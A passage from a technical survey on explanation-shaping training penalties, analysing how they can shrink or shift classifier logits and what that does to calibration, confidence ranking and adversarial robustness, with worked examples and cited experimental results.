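Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as $a$ grows. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best scale is 2.8 and the model gives the correct class a probability of 94%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best scale is 1.2 and the probability is 76%. The direction $w$ is the same throughout, so the model uses the same evidence in the same proportions.

Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori note in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) that, for a network with a single linear layer, penalising the gradients of all the logits is the same as weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights. Conversely, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) observes that weight decay and logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly, both lower the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outputs can change with the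 input. Smaller gradients after guided training are therefore not enough to conclude that the model uses different evidence, because ordinary weight decay could also shrink them.

### Gradients of the loss can shrink in two ways

Double backpropagation and several other penalties use the gradient of the loss instead. Let $J$ be the logit Jacobian, the table of derivatives $\partial z_k/\partial x_d$ with one row per class and one column per input value. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, and $y$ the label written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the correct class is $t$, the cross-entropy is $-z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, and the chain rule then gives

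$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = J^{\top}(p-y).$$

Varga and colleagues use this formula to show that double backpropagation penalises a combination of the logit gradients weighted by the prediction errors. Multiplying the logits by $c$ multiplies $J$ by $c$ and also changes $p$. If the model classifies the input correctly, larger logits bring $p$ closer to $y$, and eventually the error shrinks much faster than $J$ grows.

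In the two-class example, the gradient has length

$$a(1-p_1) = \frac{a}{1+e^{am}}.$$

For $m=1$, the length is 0.048 at $a=0.1$, peaks at 0.278 near $a=1.28$, and falls to 0.033 at $a=5$. A correctly classified input can therefore have a low penalty because its logits are either very small or very large. At $m=-1$, where the model is wrong, the length is $a/(1+e^{-a})$, which rises from 0.052 at $a=0.1$ to 4.97 at $a=5$, so only shrinking the logits lowers the penalty.

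Whether the logits stay small or grow without limit can depend on their scale at the start of training. Suppose gradient descent adjusts only $a$, on a single input with $m=1$, using double backpropagation with $\lambda=10$. If $a$ starts below about 1.09, it settles at 0.11, where the model gives the correct class a probability of 53%. If $a$ starts above that threshold, it grows without limit and the probability approaches 100%. When $\lambda$ is below about 3.8, $a$ has no value at which to settle, so the logits grow from any starting scale.

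Increasing the logits lowers the penalty much less effectively when the model misclassifies some of its training data. If one input in a hundred has $m=-1$ and the rest have $m=1$, the average squared gradient at $a=5$ is 0.25, compared with 0.001 if the model classifies every input correctly. Larger logits therefore lower the penalty mainly in models that fit nearly all their training data, as large networks often do.

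The choice of output to differentiate determines which of these routes are open. This table gives the length of the gradient for four choices in the same example:

| Gradient in the penalty | $a=0.1$, correct | $a=1.28$, correct | $a=5$, correct | $a=5$, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the logits | 0.10 | 1.28 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Sum of the log-probabilities | 0.005 | 0.72 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
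| Loss | 0.048 | 0.278 | 0.033 | 4.97 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.025 | 0.218 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Ross and colleagues chose the penalty in the second row because log-probabilities performed best in practice. Ross and Doshi-Velez call its unmasked version "certainty sensitivity", since it measures how quickly the prediction moves towards or away from equal probabilities. The only way to lower it is to shrink the logits. A penalty on the gradient of the probability has the opposite weakness, because it is low for any very confident answer, even a wrong one.

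Fading loss gradients also cause problems in training-data attribution, which traces a language model's output to the documents it learned from. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with respect to the logits does not fade this way. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the logits. If an explanation-shaping penalty used the log-odds, large logits would no longer lower the penalty, but small logits still would.

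Experiments on real networks give indirect evidence of both routes. Varga and colleagues trained a small network on 2,000 images of handwritten digits. The best $\lambda$ was 50 for a penalty on the loss gradient and 0.03 for a penalty on the gradient of a random combination of logits. The loss-gradient penalty also needed more careful tuning, probably because it vanishes as the network fits the training set. In other runs, they tracked the sum of the squared weights. Without weight decay, a stronger penalty on the loss gradient made the weights smaller. With weight decay, it made them larger, up to a $\lambda$ of about 20, where accuracy collapsed and the weights began to shrink. Both results would be expected if training can take either route, but weight size is only a rough guide to logit size.

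The same paper suggests that training reaches rescaling more easily than the step-shaped response. When Varga and colleagues fitted a network to 100 noisy points from a sine curve and penalised the gradient at those points, the fitted curve became smoother everywhere. The network could make flat steps, since it could fit a version of the data in which every point had a second point 0.001 away at the same height. However, the curved boundary in Heo and colleagues' experiment shows that training sometimes satisfies the penalty only at the training points.

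### Adding the same function to every logit

Shrinking the logits costs some task loss. The shift that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, which adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, costs nothing, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a network has two inputs and the logits $(2x_1+3x_2,\ 0)$, and an annotator marks $x_2$ as irrelevant. The gradient of the first logit is $(2,3)$, so a penalty on its second entry is high. Subtracting $3x_2$ from both logits gives $(2x_1,\ -3x_2)$. The first logit's gradient is now $(2,0)$, so the penalty is zero and $x_2$ no longer appears in the saliency map for class 1. But the difference between the logits is still $2x_1+3x_2$, so the model relies on $x_2$ exactly as before. At $x_1=x_2=1$, both versions give class 1 a probability of 99%, and changing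 $x_2$ to $-1$ lowers it to 27% in both.

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding one fixed vector to the readout weights of every class shifts all the logits for a given image by the same amount. If the final representation contains a shortcut as a separate feature, adding such a vector can remove the shortcut from one class's map without changing any prediction.

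Penalties differ in how much they allow this:

- A penalty on one class's logit, such as the correct one, allows it completely.
- A penalty on the gradients of all the logits allows it in part. In the example, the squared gradients add up to 13. Splitting the difference equally between the two logits lowers this to 6.5, and no other shift can lower it further.
- A penalty on probabilities, the loss or differences between logits doesn't allow it, because $g$ cancels.

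The last group includes double backpropagation, the summed log-probabilities of Ross and colleagues, and the robust version of integrated gradients by Chen and colleagues, which attributes the loss. It also includes a penalty from *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018), by Yu, Xu and colleagues. They take the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit and penalise the gradient of the result, because that gradient points in the direction that leads fastest to a mistake. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all of these penalties unchanged, but rescaling the logits changes them.

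Another weakness of loss gradients is that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can change them greatly, as Srinivas and Fleuret show. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient for each input value by as much as 1. On examples where the model is confident, the true loss gradient is close to zero, so random variation from training can easily dominate it.

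In language models, the choice of output also changes the explanation. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their attribution for the next token, using that token's logit, log-probability or probability. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Shifts can't explain the 0.47, since they change neither log-probability nor probability. At a single input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by a positive number, so the ranking stays the same. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from other parts of the attribution procedure.

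Ordinary networks give sensible saliency maps, which is puzzling if one logit's gradient can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of that logit's class, although softmax classification doesn't require this. When they penalised gradient size while training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.6%. They then changed random images step by step to increase a chosen class's logit. A separately trained classifier recognised the intended class in 80% of the results, compared with 59% without the penalty. The penalised network's gradients were also better at identifying unimportant pixels, even when used to explain the unpenalised network. The penalty seems to have had a beneficial side effect, improving a part of the logits that doesn't affect predictions.

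### The same features with a different classification head

The freedom to shift logits affects explanations even when no explanation-shaping penalty is present. Gairola and colleagues took image models that had already learned their features, froze them, and trained only a new linear layer to classify ImageNet photographs. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

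$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\sum_k \big[\,y_k \log \sigma(z_k) + (1-y_k)\log(1-\sigma(z_k))\,\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This loss changes when all the logits shift together. In the earlier example at $x_1=x_2=1$ with label 1, the logits $(5,0)$ give a loss of 0.700 and the shifted logits $(2,-3)$ give 0.176. The lowest loss for the same difference is 0.158, at $(2.5,-2.5)$. With two classes, the loss for a given difference is always lowest when each logit is half the difference, with opposite signs. Here the first logit becomes $x_1+1.5x_2$, so its saliency map shows both features in the right proportions.

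To test explanations, Gairola and colleagues arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the correct photograph. They first built two linear layers that gave identical predictions on every image but differed by a shift. One scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%. They then compared layers trained with the two losses, using layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a prediction's score backwards through the network. The models in this comparison had the same architecture but had learned their features in different ways, without class labels:

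| Source of the frozen features | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (images only) | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 (images only) | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL (images only) | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 19% | 51% |

Changing the loss for one layer, with less than a tenth of the model's parameters, affected the explanations more than changing how the model had learned its features. Predictive accuracy changed little. In three transformer models, it went from 73.2% to 72.8%, from 77.2% to 77.6% and from 76.3% to 75.1%. In the same models, the scores of three other attribution methods rose by 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points. But Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, and the method that multiplies each input by its gradient did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

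Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that the shift causes the difference between the trained layers. The two hand-built layers show that a shift alone can have an effect this large. But the two losses also differ in other ways, such as how strongly they push down the logits of wrong classes, so the comparison between trained layers doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. This result makes the matched baseline more important for developers, because if the guided model and its baseline have different classification losses, the loss alone could explain a large difference in their saliency maps.

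### Penalties that ignore scale

Penalising each gradient's share of the total, instead of its size, is one way to prevent a model from lowering the penalty by rescaling its logits. Dembinsky et al. and Younesian et al. do this by dividing by the total gradient. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) does something similar for text, normalising the words' integrated-gradient scores before comparing them with a target.

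The problem isn't limited to saliency maps. Hsu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, study autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and reconstruct the image from them. They want each latent to control one aspect of the image independently, such as an object's shape or the position of a robot arm. An existing method, the Hessian penalty, adds up the squares of the mixed second derivatives $H_{ij}$, which measure how much latent $i$ changes the effect of latent $j$ on an output or activation. Training can reduce this sum without making the latents more independent, either by shrinking the activations or by stretching the latents. In their experiments with the original penalty, the activations it acted on did become smaller. They replaced it with

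$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of latent $i$. If a latent doubles in size, its $\sigma$ doubles and the corresponding derivatives fall to compensate. If the activations shrink, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink equally.

A recent experiment compares a normalised penalty with general shrinkage. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, train networks to tell the time of day from a photograph of a plant. The network outputs two numbers, which define an arrow on a plane. The arrow's direction gives the time, like a hand on a 24-hour clock. Its length has no effect on the predicted time, much as a shift common to all logits has no effect on a classifier's probabilities. Their penalty is the share of the squared gradient that affects only the length:

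$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\lVert J_{\text{length}}\rVert^2}{\lVert J\rVert^2}\right].$$

Without the denominator, making the network less sensitive to everything would minimise the penalty. Their controls therefore include a generic penalty on gradient size. The averages over three random seeds were:

| Training | Share of gradient affecting only length | Error (hours) |
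|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.200 | 1.08 |
| Generic gradient penalty | 0.194 | 1.08 |
| Normalised penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.167 | 1.09 |
| Normalised penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 0.143 | 1.78 |
| Output rescaled to length 1 | 0.000 | 1.07 |

The generic penalty hardly changed the share, so the normalised penalty did more than shrink gradients. But the weaker version had only a modest effect, and rescaling the output removed all of the unwanted sensitivity without a penalty. With ten new seeds, Bin Zaqy and Bent found no detectable difference in error between the weaker penalty and no penalty.

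The normalised penalty still changed the scale of the output. The average length of the arrow was 0.96 without a penalty, 1.24 with the strong penalty, and 0.92 with a control that penalised sensitivity in the arrow's direction instead. Because the normalised penalty ignores scale, it doesn't directly push the scale up or down, but it doesn't hold it fixed either.

The change in length also distorted the evaluation. A common formula for the error takes the inverse cosine of the dot product between the output and the correct direction, but this gives the right error only if the output has length 1. A prediction that is two hours off would appear to be 2.25 hours off at a length of 0.96, and exactly right at 1.24. Bin Zaqy and Bent had used this formula to choose which stage of training to keep, and in all three runs with the strong penalty this led them to keep the first pass through the data.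 They later corrected the error values in the table, but the 1.78-hour figure still reflects that choice as well as the penalty.

Normalising a penalty on a single logit doesn't prevent shifts, and can even encourage large ones. With the logits $(2x_1+3x_2,\ 0)$, the unwanted feature $x_2$ accounts for 60% of the first logit's gradient. Adding $97x_1$ to both logits gives $(99x_1+3x_2,\ 97x_1)$, which lowers that share to 3% without changing any prediction. The normalised penalty falls because the permitted part of the map has grown. The shift also makes the raw logits much larger. A normalised penalty on the difference between the logits would rule this out.

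Another approach fixes the size of the logits. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) divides the logits by their length and by a constant $\tau$ before computing the cross-entropy, so making them larger no longer lowers the task loss. A developer who combined this with a gradient penalty would have to apply the penalty to the normalised logits too. Applying it to the raw logits would make shrinkage worse, because training could bring the penalty close to zero by shrinking them without raising the task loss. The method also keeps the task loss from falling below a certain value, about 0.80 with ten classes and $\tau=1$, which can make training difficult.

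### Few direct measurements of logit size

Researchers rarely report the size of a classifier's logits with and without an explanation-shaping penalty. Yu and colleagues found that their penalty made gradients about five times smaller on 1,000 test images, but they don't report the size of the logits. The reduction may have come partly from a smaller logit scale and partly from a real change in how the network responds to pixels. The closest direct measurements are Bin Zaqy and Bent's arrow lengths and Hsu and colleagues' shrinking activations, but neither study measured class logits.

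Changing the training objective can greatly change the size of the logits, even without a gradient penalty. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compared small classifiers trained by predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation, with ten seeds for each objective. The average length of the logit vector was 11.5 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error. Yet confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with scores of 0.842 and 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluation that only ranks answers by confidence could therefore miss a fifteenfold change in logit size.

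## Effects on confidence and calibration

The size of a model's logits matters because people act on the probabilities computed from them. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a second reader whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. If a training penalty shrinks the logits, every scan might go to a second reader even though no diagnosis has changed. Shrinking the logits can improve calibration if the model was overconfident, but otherwise makes it worse.

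### Expected calibration error

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class. They then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

If a model's predictions fall into two bins, the first might have 600 predictions with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 90%, and the second 400 predictions with an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then $0.6 \times 0.06 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.056$. Both bins raise the total because ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show that the first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident.

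Wang (2023) points out in *Calibration in Deep Learning* that binning also loses detail. If half the predictions in a bin have 91% confidence and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have 99% confidence and are right 91% of the time, the bin's average confidence equals its average accuracy, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax:

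$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A developer chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out validation data, without retraining the network. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predicted class.

A two-class model that is right 90% of the time and has a logit difference of 2.2 on every input has a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-2.2}) = 0.90$, so it is well calibrated. If a penalty halves the difference to 1.1, confidence falls to 0.75. Accuracy is still 90%, so the model is now underconfident by 15 points, and its cross-entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.40. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 restores both the confidence and the cross-entropy.

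The same halving would help an overconfident model. If the difference is 4.4 and accuracy is the same, the model's confidence is 99%, 9 points too high. Halving the difference lowers it to 90%. Many neural networks start out overconfident because ordinary training tends to enlarge their logits.

A strong enough penalty can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. In the earlier example with logit scale $a$ and a penalty of $\lambda a^2$, the model gave the correct training label a probability of 94% at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 76% at $\lambda = 0.1$. If it is equally confident on new inputs but right on only 90% of them, it is 4 points overconfident at the first setting and 14 points underconfident at the second. It would be calibrated at a $\lambda$ of about 0.023, but the explanation loss does not favour that value, because a smaller gradient always lowers the penalty.

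*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) finds the same pattern in logistic regression, a linear classifier, which was overconfident with weak regularization and underconfident with strong regularization. The result applies directly to gradient penalties on linear classifiers, because penalizing the logit gradients of such a model amounts to weight decay. Calibration was better when the regularization strength minimized test loss than when it minimized test error. Accuracy differed little between the two strengths, which suggests that a developer who tunes $\lambda$ only for accuracy could easily miss the calibrated range.

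### What soft labels do to the final representation

The most detailed evidence on shrinkage and calibration in deep networks comes from training with soft labels, which set the target probability for every class below 100%. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2024) studied three methods. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the other classes, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and adjusts the label to match. With all three, very large logits raise the training loss.

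Park and colleagues moved the final representations towards zero in 100 equal steps and recorded when the predicted class first changed. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, it changed after step 98 on average. The direction of the representation therefore almost entirely determines the class, while its length affects the confidence. Shrinking a representation $f$ by a factor $T$ gives class $k$ the logit $w_k\cdot f/T + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds the readout weights and $b_k$ is a constant bias. Temperature scaling gives $(w_k\cdot f + b_k)/T$, which is nearly the same because the biases were close to zero.

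All three methods shrank the representations. This table shows some of the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Training | Representation size | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary labels | 0.62 | 76.1% | 0.074 |
| ResNet50 | Label smoothing | 0.29 | 77.1% | 0.042 |
| ResNet50 | Mixup | 0.30 | 76.6% | 0.202 |
| Swin-T | Ordinary labels | 1.38 | 75.8% | 0.095 |
| Swin-T | Mixup | 0.66 | 78.2% | 0.013 |
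| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary labels | 0.78 | 71.9% | 0.028 |
| MobileNetV2 | All three methods | 0.28 | 72.0% | 0.367 |

Shrinkage helped Swin-T but was much too strong in MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2's ECE of 0.367 must come partly from underconfidence, because a model that is right 72% of the time can be at most 28 points too confident on average. Representation size only partly explains the differences in calibration. Label smoothing and Mixup gave ResNet50 representations of nearly the same size, but the ECE was almost five times higher with Mixup.

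Park and colleagues didn't test explanation-shaping penalties. A gradient penalty that shrinks the final representation or the readout weights should have a similar effect on confidence, but this is an inference. The inference wouldn't apply to a penalty on the loss gradient that made the logits grow, or to one that shrank them much more on some inputs than on others.

### Scale and ranking

Dividing the logits by a single temperature can correct a change in their overall scale, but not a change in which answers get the most confidence. Researchers evaluate how answers rank by confidence using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

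Suppose half of a two-class model's inputs are easy and half are hard, and it is right on 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. The table compares four ways it could assign confidence without changing any answer. The last column uses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy.

| Confidence | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | AUROC | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
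| Matches accuracy | 98% | 82% | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| All logits halved | 88% | 68% | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Same for every input | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy and hard swapped | 82% | 98% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Halving the logits raises the expected calibration error (ECE), but a temperature of 0.5 reverses the increase. The third model has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. For the fourth model, no temperature can reverse the order of the confidence scores, and the best temperature slightly raises the ECE.

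In real evaluations too, a model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares ways of training language models to estimate whether their answers are right. Two methods had similarly low ECE in most cases, but with few labelled examples one had a worse AUROC, which measures that separation. It had apparently learned to keep its confidence near the average accuracy whether an answer was good or bad.

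Cross-entropy and the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, are sensitive to both poor calibration and poor refinement (confidence that fails to separate correct answers from incorrect ones). But *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) warns that a single combined score can hide which of the two has improved.

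With more than two classes, changing the scale of the logits can also change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image's top logit is 1 above a single rival, with the other classes far behind, while another image's top logit is 3 above each of nine rivals. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 73% and 69%. At a temperature of 0.5, they become 88% and 98%, so the order reverses.

*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* roughly estimates how much of one confidence score's advantage over another comes from logit scale and how much from ranking, in a setting without explanation penalties. It compares two scores from the same predictive-coding networks. One is the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities. The other, an energy probe, fixes each possible class at the output in turn and measures the prediction error that remains once the network settles. The AUROC was 0.841 for softmax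 and 0.761 for the probe. Dividing the logits by about 15, which made them as small as those of networks trained with squared error, lowered softmax's AUROC to 0.789. Rescaling thus removed about 66% of softmax's advantage, and the other 34% remained as a difference in ranking.

This split is approximate because changing the temperature also reordered some answers. The analysis was not preregistered and covers one small architecture on CIFAR-10. Small logits don't by themselves imply poor ranking, since the networks trained with squared error ranked their answers about as well as those trained with cross-entropy. A network that learns with small logits can rank its answers better than one whose logits shrink only after training.

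### Measurements in models trained on explanations

Researchers have rarely measured calibration in both a model trained with an explanation-shaping penalty and its matched baseline. There seem to be no such measurements for attribution priors or saliency-guided training, and the evidence for gradient penalties and attention supervision is mostly indirect.

The closest evidence on gradient penalties comes from language models. JacHess, the method in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), penalises the first and second derivatives of each layer's representation with respect to the input. It is designed to improve robustness, but the paper also reports better calibration. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes such gains to smoothness, which makes confidence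 change gradually with the input. This can't be a complete explanation, since halving all the logits also makes confidence change more gradually, yet it made the model in the example above underconfident. Because JacHess acts on hidden layers, a penalty on the final output might affect confidence differently.

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, test a penalty on attributions directly. Their method, CME, starts from the idea that a model should not find strong evidence in a text it misclassifies. For each word, it multiplies an attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. It then takes absolute values and applies softmax to get an attribution vector $a_i$ for text $i$. With $c_i$ as the confidence, the penalty compares every misclassified text in a batch with every correctly classified one:

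$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{calib}} = \sum_{i\ \text{wrong},\ j\ \text{right}} \max\big(0,\ t_i - t_j\big)^2, \qquad t_i = \lVert a_i \rVert_2\, c_i.$$

For example, a wrong answer with an attribution size of 0.6 and a confidence of 90% has $t = 0.54$. A right answer with an attribution size of 0.5 and a confidence of 80% has $t = 0.40$, so the pair adds $0.14^2 \approx 0.02$ to the loss. Training can lower the loss by making the model less confident in the wrong answer or more confident in the right one. Because the attribution scores add up to 1, their size $\lVert a_i \rVert_2$ measures how concentrated they are, so training can also lower the loss by spreading the wrong answer's attribution over more words.

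Li and colleagues applied CME to BERT and to RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. They tested each on data like its training set and on a different dataset for the same task. The BERT results, averaged over five seeds, give ECE in percentage points:

| Task and test data | Ordinary | CME | Ordinary, with temperature | CME, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, same dataset | 2.54 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
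| Inference, new dataset | 7.09 | 2.65 | 3.61 | 1.59 |
| Paraphrase, same dataset | 2.71 | 1.66 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase, new dataset | 8.51 | 7.77 | 7.15 | 1.59 |
| Common sense, same dataset | 2.49 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Common sense, new dataset | 12.62 | 11.64 | 12.83 | 2.11 |

CME also lowered RoBERTa's ECE in all six tests before temperature scaling and in five of the six after it. Test accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case. On the new common-sense dataset, temperature scaling removed most of BERT's remaining calibration error with CME, but none without it. CME may have changed which answers get high confidence, leaving mainly confidence that was too high or too low overall, but the difference could also reflect how well each temperature suited the new data.

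This penalty was designed to improve calibration, so the improvement is not a side effect. The experiment shows that a loss on attributions can be compatible with good calibration. But the loss also includes the confidence itself, which may account for much of the improvement. The baseline accuracies come from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not fully matched.

Standard evaluations of attention supervision towards human rationales leave out calibration. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the metrics for hate-speech classifiers into one protocol. It covers accuracy, agreement with human rationales, fidelity and how concentrated the attention is, but not calibration error. The nearest metric is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, a model that gives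 "hateful" a probability of 67% gets a perfect score of zero. For one method, they changed the attention target from words that most annotators marked to words that any annotator marked, while keeping the majority label. The divergence fell from 0.180 to 0.124 on English posts but barely differed on Portuguese ones (0.061 and 0.063). The choice of rationale might therefore affect confidence, but the experiments used one random seed and this comparison doesn't include a model without attention supervision.

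The most careful comparison uses altered training data instead of a penalty. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) recorded where eight experts looked on 80 chest X-rays and blacked out the regions they had not viewed. They trained networks on the masked images, then retrained only the final layer on ordinary X-rays. They compared the results with a matched baseline for each of seven architectures, using ten seeds each. For telling normal from abnormal scans, the average expected calibration error fell from 0.142 without gaze data to 0.116 with one expert's gaze and 0.069–0.080 with groups of three to eight experts. For grading severity in four classes, it fell less, from 0.301 to 0.275–0.294.

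These gains may come from higher accuracy rather than a change in confidence. The groups also improved the classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the classes, by 5–7 percentage points, and higher accuracy lowers the ECE of an overconfident model even if its probabilities stay the same. Larger groups also supplied more masked images, so the design can't separate the effect of several experts from that of more training data. Kittisut and colleagues note that always predicting the overall rate of abnormal scans would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.087. The expert groups' Brier scores were hardly better, at 0.085–0.087, even though their models, unlike a constant prediction, could distinguish between scans.

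Language models can also learn from explanations in ordinary prose, and *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) measures calibration after that kind of training.

### Poor calibration also distorts explanations

Many explanation methods hide part of an input and measure how far the model's probability falls, so their results depend on calibration. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 95% on a photograph and 60% when the background is covered. The method would attribute the full 35-point drop to the background. But if the model still identifies 85% of photographs altered this way correctly, a calibrated model's probability would have fallen only 10 points. The other 25 points come from the model underestimating its accuracy on unfamiliar images.

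Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, derive a general version of this. Let $v(S)$ be the average reduction in cross-entropy when a model sees the features in $S$ compared with seeing none. They prove that

$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_Y \,\Vert\, f_{\emptyset}\big) + I(f_S; Y) - \text{CE}_{\text{KL}}(f_S).$$

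The first term measures how far the model's predictions are from the true class frequencies $P_Y$ when all features are hidden. The second is the information that its predictions from $S$ carry about the label $Y$, and the third is the calibration error of those predictions, measured with KL divergence. Two feature sets that carry equal information can therefore get different importance scores if the model is worse calibrated on one of them.

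The paper also proves a bound on the error in the explanation of a single prediction, but it is too loose to be much use. At 95% probability, the bound on the average squared error is at least 4.9, but for Shapley values, a common attribution method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of hidden features, the squared error can't exceed 4 when the output is a probability.

The experiments are stronger evidence. On ImageNet photographs with parts blacked out, a vision transformer's calibration error reached 0.262 at the worst level of masking. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to intact images, raised this maximum to 0.306. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each range of masking and lowered it to 0.008. ReCalX left the predicted classes unchanged but made the explanations more stable when the input changed slightly. On electricity-market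 data, retraining a model without the three features ranked highest after ReCalX raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the three ranked highest before it.

None of these models was trained with an explanation-shaping penalty, but the dependence matters for evaluating models that were. Suppose covering the corners of a toy image lowers the logit difference from 2.2 to 0, so that the probability falls 40 points, from 90% to 50%. If a penalty has halved all the logits, the probability falls only 25 points, from 75% to 50%. The model appears to rely less on the corners, although the relative weights of the different parts of the image are unchanged. Common fidelity tests that delete the highlighted words and measure the loss of confidence have the same problem. Matching the two models' temperatures on intact images would fix this toy case, but the vision transformer's results show that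 real models may need a separate correction for altered images.

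## Effects on robustness to attacks and noise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, sometimes too slightly to see, to make a model give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find these alterations by following the input gradient. Gradient penalties shrink that gradient, so they might make a model harder to fool. Researchers measure this by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attack may change every pixel value by up to a limit $\varepsilon$. A model can have high robust accuracy against a weak attack even if a better attack would fool it almost every time.

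### Why small gradients should help

For a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. If $\delta$ is small enough to ignore the last term, the most damaging change moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes this change in a single step. It raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so halving the gradient halves the damage.

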